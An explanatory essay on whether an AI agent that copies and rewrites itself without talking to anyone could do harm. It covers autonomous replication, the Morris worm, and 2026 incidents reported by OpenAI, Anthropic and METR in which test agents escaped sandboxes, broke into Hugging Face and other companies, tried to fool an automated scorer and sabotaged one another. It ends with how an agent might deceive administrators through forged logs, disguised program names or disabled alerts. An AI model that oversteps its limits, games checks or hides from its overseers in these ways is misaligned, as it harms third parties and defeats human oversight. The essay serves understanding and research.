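# Could an AI that never talks to people still be dangerous if it can copy and change itself?

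## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it produces becomes actions such as running a program, opening a file or logging in to another computer. Most agents work for somebody who sets a task and reads the result. Some researchers worry about an agent that runs without anyone instructing it or talking to it, copies itself onto other machines, changes itself and spreads across the internet. They call this autonomous replication and adaptation, and they usually discuss it as one route to loss of control, when people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off.

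A good deal of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that mislead people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to influence and manipulation, and defines "sandbagging" as a model performing below its real ability on a test, possibly to avoid further restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a scientific meeting in Singapore, calls for tests that still work on a model that hides its aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, repeats an earlier warning that strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication could make advanced agents hard to control. Lying and manipulation require somebody to mislead or manipulate, so a newcomer could reasonably ask why an agent that never meets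 anybody would be dangerous at all.

### Three meanings of "never interacts with humans"

Whether that conclusion holds depends on what "never interacts" means, and the phrase covers at least three situations. An agent might hold no conversations but still work on networks that people use, for instance by moving files and starting programs on a company's server. It might deal only with other programs, for instance by requesting data from a weather service or renting computing time through an automated interface. Or it might run on a sealed computer, with no network connection and no output that anyone reads.

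The newcomer is right, or very nearly, about the sealed computer. An agent that cannot affect anything outside its box can do little harm beyond wasting electricity. It is also close to useless, because nobody benefits from a result that no person reads and no machine acts on. In practice, researchers use a looser form of isolation, which Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing. They restrict what a system can directly affect, for example by cutting off the internet or limiting which files it can open. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran self-spreading software with a language model inside it on an isolated network of 33 machines. The experiment changed nothing outside that network except through its results, which the researchers read and published, as intended. Sandboxes can also fail, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*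 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, escaped from one.

An agent can spread only if it can reach a second computer, which rules out the case of the sealed computer. Guan and colleagues sealed a group of machines together, which lets copies spread within the group but not beyond it. An agent free to move across the internet has no such limit, so the cases that matter are the agent that works silently on people's networks and the agent that deals only with programs.

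These two are more similar than they seem. Nearly every program on the internet belongs to a person or organisation that uses it, so an agent that interferes with a program may well affect its owner. The term "no-dialogue agent" covers both. It means an AI that acts on computers and networks but exchanges no messages with operators or users.

An agent that emails a stranger to trick them out of a password is talking to someone, even if it has no operator, so it is not a no-dialogue agent while it does this. An agent that a person instructs only at the start is harder to classify. In one experiment, Air and colleagues gave an agent a single written prompt, and it then copied itself along a chain of machines with no human taking part. Each copy passed the same prompt to the next, so the later copies got their instructions from another copy. It seems sensible to count such an agent as no-dialogue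 from the moment the person steps away. It may still have instructions after that point, either in a file it carries or in habits left over from training.

### What an agent is made of

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents differ from earlier generative AI in that "they can act", directly affecting the systems they connect to. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket instead of just listing the trains, as a chatbot would.

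Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe how a language-model agent works. An ordinary program sends the model a text that states a goal and lists the types of action available. The model writes a reply naming an action, sometimes after reasoning at length. The program carries out the action, adds the outcome to the text and sends the longer text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or the run ends for another reason, such as the agent getting stuck in a loop. The agent therefore writes all the time, even when it has nobody to talk to, because a piece of software reads what it writes.

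That surrounding program is the harness, which many papers call scaffolding. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions. For example, a harness can let a model pass a long sum to a calculator app.

The model itself is a file of numbers called weights. They record the strength of the connections in a neural network, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output improves. Like a film on a hard drive, the file can be copied without changing the original, and anyone who has a copy and suitable software and hardware can run it. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models in the experiments by Air and colleagues, take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

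Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as a translation app does when someone points a phone at a foreign menu. Small models can run on a phone. Large ones need expensive processors with a lot of memory, so an agent that has copied its weights to a new machine does not yet have a working copy of itself there.

Companies keep the weights of many leading models on their own servers, and customers use those models by sending requests. The maker of an open-weight model instead puts the weights online, where anyone can download them, and cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated July 2026, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Open-weight models matter here because an agent that runs on one does not depend on a company that could close its account.

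A worm is software that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry contained no AI. Guan and colleagues point out that worms of that generation carried a fixed set of break-in methods that their makers had chosen in advance, and owners could stop them by repairing the flaws those methods exploited.

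An AI self-replicates when it produces a separate working copy of itself that can do the same. A language-model agent has to get its weights, harness and prompt onto the new machine and start inference there. Self-modification is a change an AI makes to its own code, instructions, memory or weights, and the term also covers training a successor.

### Capability, propensity and permission

Capability is what a system can do when told to, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open most of the front doors on a street but no propensity to do so.

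Much of the experimental work on self-replication measures only capability. Kinniment and colleagues say they were testing their agents' "ability" and not their "inclination". When a model refused a step, a human overseer overrode the refusal so that the run could continue. This happened ten times in one run that involved a fraudulent email. The standing prompt for the simplest of their agents also gave it the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. These results cannot show what an agent would do if left to itself, and the researchers did not claim that they did.

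Air and colleagues likewise told their agents to break into a machine and install a copy there, and they put propensity outside the scope of the experiment. Their headline success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts at the first target, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring how often a model can do the task, but a measure of how often it does the task when asked should include them. Neither rate measures how often a model would do it without being asked.

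Capability can also rise while propensity stays the same. Air and colleagues write that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. This is somewhat reassuring, but Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which weakens any inference from good behaviour in tests. Propensity also depends on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tried to replicate when put under operational pressure.

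An agent that is "free to copy itself" has permission to do so, but it may lack the capability or the propensity. Some loss-of-control research has concentrated on permissions and surroundings because so little is known about capabilities and propensities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* quotes an earlier analysis that gave this reason, and describes the evidence on both as scattered and unevenly evaluated. Propensity matters less when a person supplies the motive. Someone who deliberately releases an AI worm can instruct it to spread in its prompt, so the worm needs only the capability.

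### Where the worry comes from

The theory of self-copying machines long predates computer viruses. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what kind of logical organisation would be sufficient for an automaton to reproduce itself. He worked on an imaginary grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, which changed by a fixed rule that depended on the neighbouring cells. On this grid he designed a machine with a tape that held the machine's own description. The machine first followed the tape as instructions to build a second machine. It then copied the tape without interpreting it and attached the copy to the new machine, which could repeat the process. Arthur Burks completed the work for publication in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The agent that Air and colleagues started similarly followed its prompt and also passed it on unchanged. Von Neumann's machine has no contact with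 people and poses no threat to them, because its grid is almost completely isolated from the outside world.

The idea of machines that improve themselves has a separate origin in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition assumes a machine that talks to people, so a no-dialogue agent would not meet it. Good's premise has also become less speculative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports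 that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its own software as of May 2026.

The current term brings copying and adjustment together. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, trace it to July 2023 and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and then went by the name ARC Evals. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, say that a system is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

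- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off the list. They wanted a measure that would still be useful if a system's weights had already leaked, so a system can meet the definition without being able to steal its own weights from its developer. The list also omits deception, though they later mention manipulation and deception, along with ransomware and blackmail, among the "low-tech" threats that a very large population of copies could pose. Anthropic's version of the idea, as Pan and colleagues quote it, includes "deceiving humans" among the abilities tested. The people who framed the threat have therefore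 not agreed on whether deception is part of it or only one of the tools an agent might use.

The 2023 agents were far from able to do any of this. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all of which the researchers considered easier than replicating in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest, such as finding a password in a set of files. One agent, assigned to obtain a particular student's login details, researched a different person with the same name. The researchers warned that their results could not rule out that near-future systems would be able to replicate in the wild. By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) had reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that some models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests.

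Whether a no-dialogue agent is dangerous depends on several narrower questions. Can it do harm without addressing anyone? If so, does it need to deceive people, and what would count as deception when it says nothing? Can it copy itself in practice, and onto what kind of machine? Could people stop it once it had spread? What danger does its ability to rewrite itself add? If its copies differ and some spread better than others, would they evolve?

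## How an AI can do harm without talking to anyone

An AI agent that never talks to people can still do harm if three premises hold. The first is that people depend on shared computers, networks, money and electric power. The second is that an agent can act on at least some of these directly, because machines carry out the commands it writes. The third is that such actions can injure people even if no one speaks to them or intends an injury, as a burst water main can when it floods houses. How likely or serious the harm would be depends on the agent and the machines it reaches.

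### Testing the premises

In 2024 a cybersecurity firm sent out a faulty software update, and computers failed around the world. Airlines grounded flights, and the failure disrupted hospitals, financial companies, small businesses and government offices. It involved no attack and no message to anyone. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press report, Ortutay (2026) says the episode showed how much depends on a few providers of key computing services. But people depend on some machines much more than others. If an agent crashes a spare laptop, the owner might lose an hour, while the same crash on the computer that schedules a hospital's operations could do a patient much greater harm.

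The 2026 incidents described below also show that an agent can act directly on computers and networks, so the second premise is well supported there. The evidence for money is weaker. According to Anthropic, in one of those incidents the model Claude Mythos 5 needed to pay for a phone number, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency, but failed. Human criminals often steal money through computers, so this failure probably reveals more about one model's abilities than about any general barrier. For electric power, the premise is an extrapolation. Ortutay lists attacks on electrical grids and water systems among the possible results of an AI takeover of the internet, but none of the incidents below involved either.

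The third premise depends on what counts as an injury. Most people would agree that a shopkeeper who cannot take payments for a day has suffered a loss, although a slow computer rarely injures anybody if only bodily harm counts. US law has similarly recognised such losses for decades. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) quotes a federal statute under which an intruder could commit a felony without any contact with the victim. It applied to people who intentionally entered certain computers without authorisation and thereby destroyed information or prevented authorised use, if the losses reached $1,000 within a year.

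People judge a driver who hits a cyclist on purpose differently from one who falls asleep and hits her, but the cyclist's injuries can be the same.

### Channels of harm

The simplest way for such an AI to do harm is to use up computing capacity. A computer has limited memory and processor time, and a program that takes enough of either will hold up everyone else's work. On 4 July 2026, an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages to the company's agents went down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the outage to sustained, heavy activity by those agents.

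Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that showed a similar effect. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that tried for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Requesting slots that often might have worked for a single agent, but it ruined the system once they all did.

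Unauthorised access can do harm even when the intruder changes nothing. The system's owner cannot tell at first what the intruder did, so they have to investigate, replace passwords and perhaps warn customers.

An AI can do more direct harm by corrupting or deleting data. The owner may be able to restore a deleted record from a backup, but a wrong record can be worse because people keep relying on it. For example, a doctor will probably ask about allergies if that part of a patient's record is blank, but may prescribe the wrong drug if the entry is false.

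Theft on a computer usually means copying, so the owner still has the original and may notice nothing. Stolen passwords can also give access to other systems. Ransomware is a borderline case. It locks files and demands payment, and an agent that sends a person this demand is no longer a no-dialogue agent. But locking the files would do much of the damage even if the demand never arrived.

Disruption of services often results from the other channels of harm. Owners who suspect an intruder can also cause it by disconnecting healthy machines along with infected ones.

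### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which linked about 60,000 computers at the time. The worm got into machines through weak passwords and flaws in common software. It copied itself onto each one and attacked others from there. One of its methods was to send commands to a program that delivers email, which ran them without anyone having to open a message.

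The program had no instructions to hurt anyone. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) reported in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that a team at MIT took it apart and found that it did not destroy data or try to, and that it left nothing behind that would activate later. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, studied three reconstructions of the code and judged it "benign in intent", provided that only one version existed. Any intent was Morris's, since the worm just followed a fixed series of steps. His motive was still unknown when Spafford returned to the subject. Spafford thought it unlikely that the release was an accident, partly because the code had nothing to stop the worm from spreading.

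Much of the trouble came from a rule about reinfection. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on Morris's appeal, he did not want a second copy on a machine that already had one, because several copies would slow the machine down, make the worm easier to notice and eventually crash the computer. The worm therefore checked each machine for an existing copy before installing itself. But Morris also feared that other programmers would set their machines to answer "yes" falsely to keep the worm out, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

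If each repeat visit by the worm has a one-in-seven chance of leaving an extra copy, a machine is more likely than not to have at least one after five such visits. That rate might have been cautious if the worm had visited each machine only once or twice, but some machines had far more than five visits. A computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempted infections between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left more than 30 copies running. The court found that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would query the same computer.

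In Spafford's slightly different account of the rule, one copy in seven never checked for others, and he considered this the likely main cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on faults in the check. It often failed when several copies reached a machine within seconds of one another, or when the machine was already slow, and the extra copies then stayed. Even a copy that was due to quit kept working for a while first. The two explanations are compatible. Extra copies slowed a machine down, which made more checks fail and left more copies running, and a machine with several copies attacked others faster.

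The effects appeared within hours. Administrators measure a machine's load by counting the programs waiting to run. A gateway machine at a quiet time usually had fewer than 10. At the University of Utah, the load rose to 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. At Purdue University the next morning, the machines were so overloaded that Spafford could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed a recurring hardware fault had come back and asked for a restart.

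The worm also made it harder to distribute instructions for stopping it. At 3.34 that morning somebody posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions, but the overloaded machines and networks took more than a day to pass it on. Eichin and Rochlis point out that many sites turned off their mail as a precaution, which cut them off from the information they needed. The research institute SRI shut down over 120 machines, and between a third and a half of them turned out to be infected. Some sites were so unsure of their own security that they stayed offline for more than three weeks.

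Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm reached. *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the US government's auditors, GAO, puts the number at up to 6,000, about a tenth of the Internet, though the full report adds the word "reportedly". Spafford put the share at less than 5%, or fewer than 3,000 machines. Eichin and Rochlis pass on a message from Stanford that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus, which is hard to reconcile with Spafford's total.

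Estimates of the cost differ far more. Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, reported that John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association had put the damage at $96 million. Cornell's inquiry called that figure "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". According to the journal, most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's estimate of $200,000. GAO found that the worm had used up processing and staff time but had done no permanent damage, and that university experts had cleared it from most sites within two days. GAO also warned that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread.

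Even $200,000 is a real loss, and it fell on people with whom neither Morris nor his program had communicated. The worm is a very clear historical case for the third premise, but it isn't evidence of what an AI agent would do, because Morris programmed it to spread.

### AI agents inside real organisations' systems

The evidence about AI agents comes mostly from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on machines set up to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got past both restrictions and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

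For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer into passing them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not include the check they were concerned about, and OpenAI notes that their efforts did not improve their scores.

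OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

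These agents communicated constantly, but with one another. OpenAI describes one agent proposing to send a dataset's owner a single polite email asking for access, and another telling it not to without explicit consent. The attack did not depend on persuading anyone at Hugging Face.

METR's account has limits. The investigators focused mainly on the week from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions was missing except where the text notes it.

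OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. These tests also asked the model to find a flag. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

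In the first incident, the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model harmed this company without ever addressing it, and Anthropic points out that the model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the software.

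In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran the episode from various points and found that the model usually continued the attack, so it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time.

By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its original search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

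Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents since July. At first it called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, arguing that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. It later concluded that this relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Anthropic now thinks that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks, a problem its pre-release audits had not shown to be this severe. It still found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, which would mean that the records at the first company disappeared because a model was trying to pass a test.

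News coverage often describes such events as AI "going rogue", which lumps together things worth separating. In October 2026 the researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In the plain sense of these words, an agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no right to use, and breaks out when it gets past the limits its operators set. It escapes fully if it can keep running where they cannot reach it. Insider infiltration would mean gaining power over the systems of the organisation that runs the agent.

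OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke in. OpenAI's agents also broke out, whereas Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents arguably also managed insider infiltration, since they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Neither company has reported a full escape. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents in its July report. OpenAI's agents ran commands on other people's servers, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model's weights left the company's control, and METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended.

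Other agents have approached people. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, during testing, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into putting malicious code into an open-source project. These are not examples of harm without dialogue, because the agents talked to their targets. But they suggest that current models will use persuasion when it seems useful, and that circumstances explain why the agents in the other incidents didn't use it.

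### Agents that sabotage each other

In one experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents, programs harmed only other programs. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the software on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

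All the models tested quickly took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs. Some of their code copied itself. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left written apologies, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. But the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

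Nobody was using the machine in this experiment, so nobody lost anything. But one agent, running on Mythos Preview, wrote in its reasoning that an endless contest would make the working system unusable. If that happened at a company, its customers would know nothing about the agents and would see only a website that kept failing. It is fair to object that the researchers had set up jobs that could not all succeed. But they had not told the agents to sabotage anything, and two departments of a large organisation could easily give conflicting orders by accident.

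Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name. A mistake that would stay small with one agent can bring down a whole system when many agents make it together, as happened with the job queue. Similarly, one copy of Morris's worm put very little load on a computer, but many copies following the same rule caused crashes.

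### The objection that the agents only did as they were trained

Some experts think these incidents show much less than the headlines suggest. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with extremely lax security. He thinks they communicated because training had rewarded it. Ortutay also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, who considers the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence. Fortune (2026) quotes another critic, who said the agents in the Anthropic case were just following human instructions.

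OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents worked as a team. It also found that a training run behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Nobody had assigned the agents a break-in at Hugging Face, though, so "exactly" goes too far. Some wrote that it was probably unauthorised and then went ahead, and a few refused to take part. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

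If Misra is right in every detail, the agents had no meaningful intentions and the companies that trained and tested them are to blame, but Hugging Face could still have been harmed. Similarly, the Morris worm did what Morris had written it to do, and it still crashed Princeton's computer. A judge held Morris responsible and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine.

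In 1988 some people went further and blamed the owners of the infected machines for poor security. Spafford compared this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house out of fireproof metal. Misra's complaint is more reasonable, because it concerns the companies that ran the tests. Hugging Face had its own security flaws, but it had no influence over how OpenAI contained its agents.

The objection does bear on how often such harm will happen. If lax testing led to the July break-ins, stricter testing should prevent many others like them. But it would help much less with an agent that already moves freely on the internet, because its developers no longer control the environment it runs in. Protection would then depend on whoever runs each machine the agent can reach. Ortutay notes that some of these operators, including schools, hospitals and water systems, can take years to repair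 software and build defences.

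## What deception means when nothing is said

People can act against an unwelcome agent only after they notice it, usually through a computer's logs or monitoring software. An agent that talks to nobody can still leave these people believing something false. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition, and philosophers, AI researchers and biologists have defined it quite differently.

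### Lying

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying has no universally accepted definition, but the traditional one requires a person to make a statement, believe that it is false, address it to someone else and intend that person to believe it. Some philosophers drop the last condition. Roy Sorensen holds that lying is just asserting what one does not believe, so a man who denies a crime that everyone in the courtroom knows he committed is still lying.

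Neither version requires the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the guards find the comrade in the cemetery and arrest him. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

Lying requires a statement, and a statement needs conventional symbols, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. A woman who wears a police uniform without being an officer is not lying, though she may well deceive people. A lie can go to a general audience, as a false advertisement does, or pass through a machine, as when somebody types false answers into a cash machine. But the liar has to think a person will receive it.

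Belief is the difficult condition to establish for an AI agent. Researchers can often check whether a sentence is false, but to call it a lie, they must also show that the model believed it was false when writing it. Anthropic faced a similar problem with its July incidents and decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

### Deceiving

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without saying anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Immanuel Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive someone they aren't addressing. Two criminals who suspect that the FBI is tapping their phone can deceive the agents listening in by mentioning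 a false meeting time to each other. Unlike lying, deception requires that someone actually comes to hold the false belief.

The traditional definition still requires an intention, which is hard to establish for an AI. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, removes that requirement by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. An AI can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals, if its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and some other outcome, such as winning a game, explains the pattern.

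One of the survey's examples of deception involves no words. AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the war game StarCraft II, learned to distract its opponents by sending forces to places it was not going to attack. Its opponents could not see the whole map, so they had to guess where it would attack from the movements they could see.

This definition still requires one mental state, a false belief in whoever is deceived. That requirement is easy to meet when the opponent is a person, but awkward when only another program is monitoring the agent.

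### The signalling account

Biologists have a similar problem with insects, which mislead one another without, as far as anyone can tell, having intentions about one another's beliefs. One solution, in Skyrms's *Signals* (2008), starts from a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Chance determines the state of the world. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act, and the payoffs depend on both the act and the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but they acquire meaning as evolution or trial and error leads senders and receivers toward higher payoffs. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities, so his account also covers bacteria.

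On this account, a signal is misleading if it moves the probabilities in the wrong direction. It is deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why benefit can take the place of intention in separating deception from accident, as any definition must. If a sender gains by misleading receivers, something such as natural selection keeps the misleading signal in use, so the receivers' errors are not accidental. In a footnote, they suggest that we might even want to talk about deceiving simple machines.

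Fallis and Lewis accept this general idea, but they think Skyrms's formula covers too much. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, each with a probability of 1/3. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so the probability for each of the others rises to 1/2. One of those two cups is empty, so the probability of something false has gone up. That alone makes the evidence misleading under Skyrms's formula, even though the player has just learned where the ball isn't. Fallis and Lewis therefore say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

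They also criticise how Skyrms measures benefit, which is to compare the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their examples, the sender gets 4 points from a misleading signal and would get nothing if the receiver knew the truth, but she would get 12 from another signal that misleads nobody. Selection would make the misleading signal rarer, so its use might just be a mistake. They also drop the requirement that the receiver loses out, because people often tell white lies for the listener's good.

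Their correction oddly implies that the victim in one of the best-known cases of animal deception may not be misled. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose that a male has a 10% chance of having a mate nearby, a 5% chance of having a predator nearby and an 85% chance of neither, and that every mate and every predator flashes. When he sees a flash, the chance of a mate rises to about 67% and the chance of a predator to about 33%. If the flash came from a predator, the probability he gives to the truth has risen from 5% to 33%. His probabilities have become more accurate, so under the correction he has not been misled.

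Fallis and Lewis accepted this result and said that the predator was sneaky but not deceptive. They thought the flash had been misleading when the mimicry was new, because it then made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a false signal stops being deceptive once receivers have "priced in" the chance that it is false. Fallis and Lewis's later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposes a different account of a signal's content, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. This seems a better result, since the firefly is one of the cases that a definition of animal deception is meant to explain.

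### Concealment, error and silence

On most definitions, deceiving people means making them believe something false, such as that Riga is the capital of Estonia, whereas concealment keeps them from knowing what the capital is. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, also count preventing a true belief as a kind of deception.

It seems useful to distinguish concealment from deception in AI agents. If an agent encrypts its files, the owner of the machine can't read them, but she can see that they exist and investigate. If the agent labels the same files as printer software, she has no reason to investigate them.

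A mistake can produce the same false belief as deception. A woman who misreads a poster and tells a friend the wrong date for a lecture has misled him, but most philosophers would not say she deceived him. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a reference has made an error. Park and colleagues would call it deception only if its false outputs were part of a pattern that served some other outcome, such as pleasing the user.

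Silence can deceive people when they have good reason to treat it as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 California case in which Eric Meza, a prospective juror, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The law treated his silence as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. Similarly, a household takes a quiet smoke alarm to mean that there is no fire, so somebody who secretly removes the battery deceives them without saying anything. An AI agent that switches off a security alert would deceive the people who rely on it in the same way.

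### Lookalikes, logs and a false tip

Camouflage is a good test of these definitions, because a camouflaged animal may not be sending a signal at all. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) count a trait as deceptive if its function is to partly copy something else and thereby put an observer in the state that thing would normally produce, but with false content. A stick insect deceives because its shape and colour make a predator register a branch. The copy can be rough, as with one viper whose tail looks only broadly like a spider but still lures birds.

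They also count animals that blend into their background as deceptive. They don't decide whether the transparent butterfly is, because a predator that looks straight through it may have misread something or may not have seen anything. A program with the same name as a routine system task would fit their definition if it had that name because administrators tend to ignore such tasks. A program that ran at night, when nobody was looking, would be hiding rather than deceiving.

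A falsified log is closer to ordinary lying. A log is a record that a computer keeps of events such as logins. Suppose an agent breaks into a server and alters the log so that its own login seems to come from the owner. The altered entry is a written statement, and like a false tax return, it can have readers its writer never meets. If the agent believes the entry is false and intends people to believe it, it has lied without having a conversation. Under the signalling account, the entry is deceptive if it makes the administrator's beliefs less accurate and that effect helps to explain why agents of this kind forge entries, regardless of what the agent believes.

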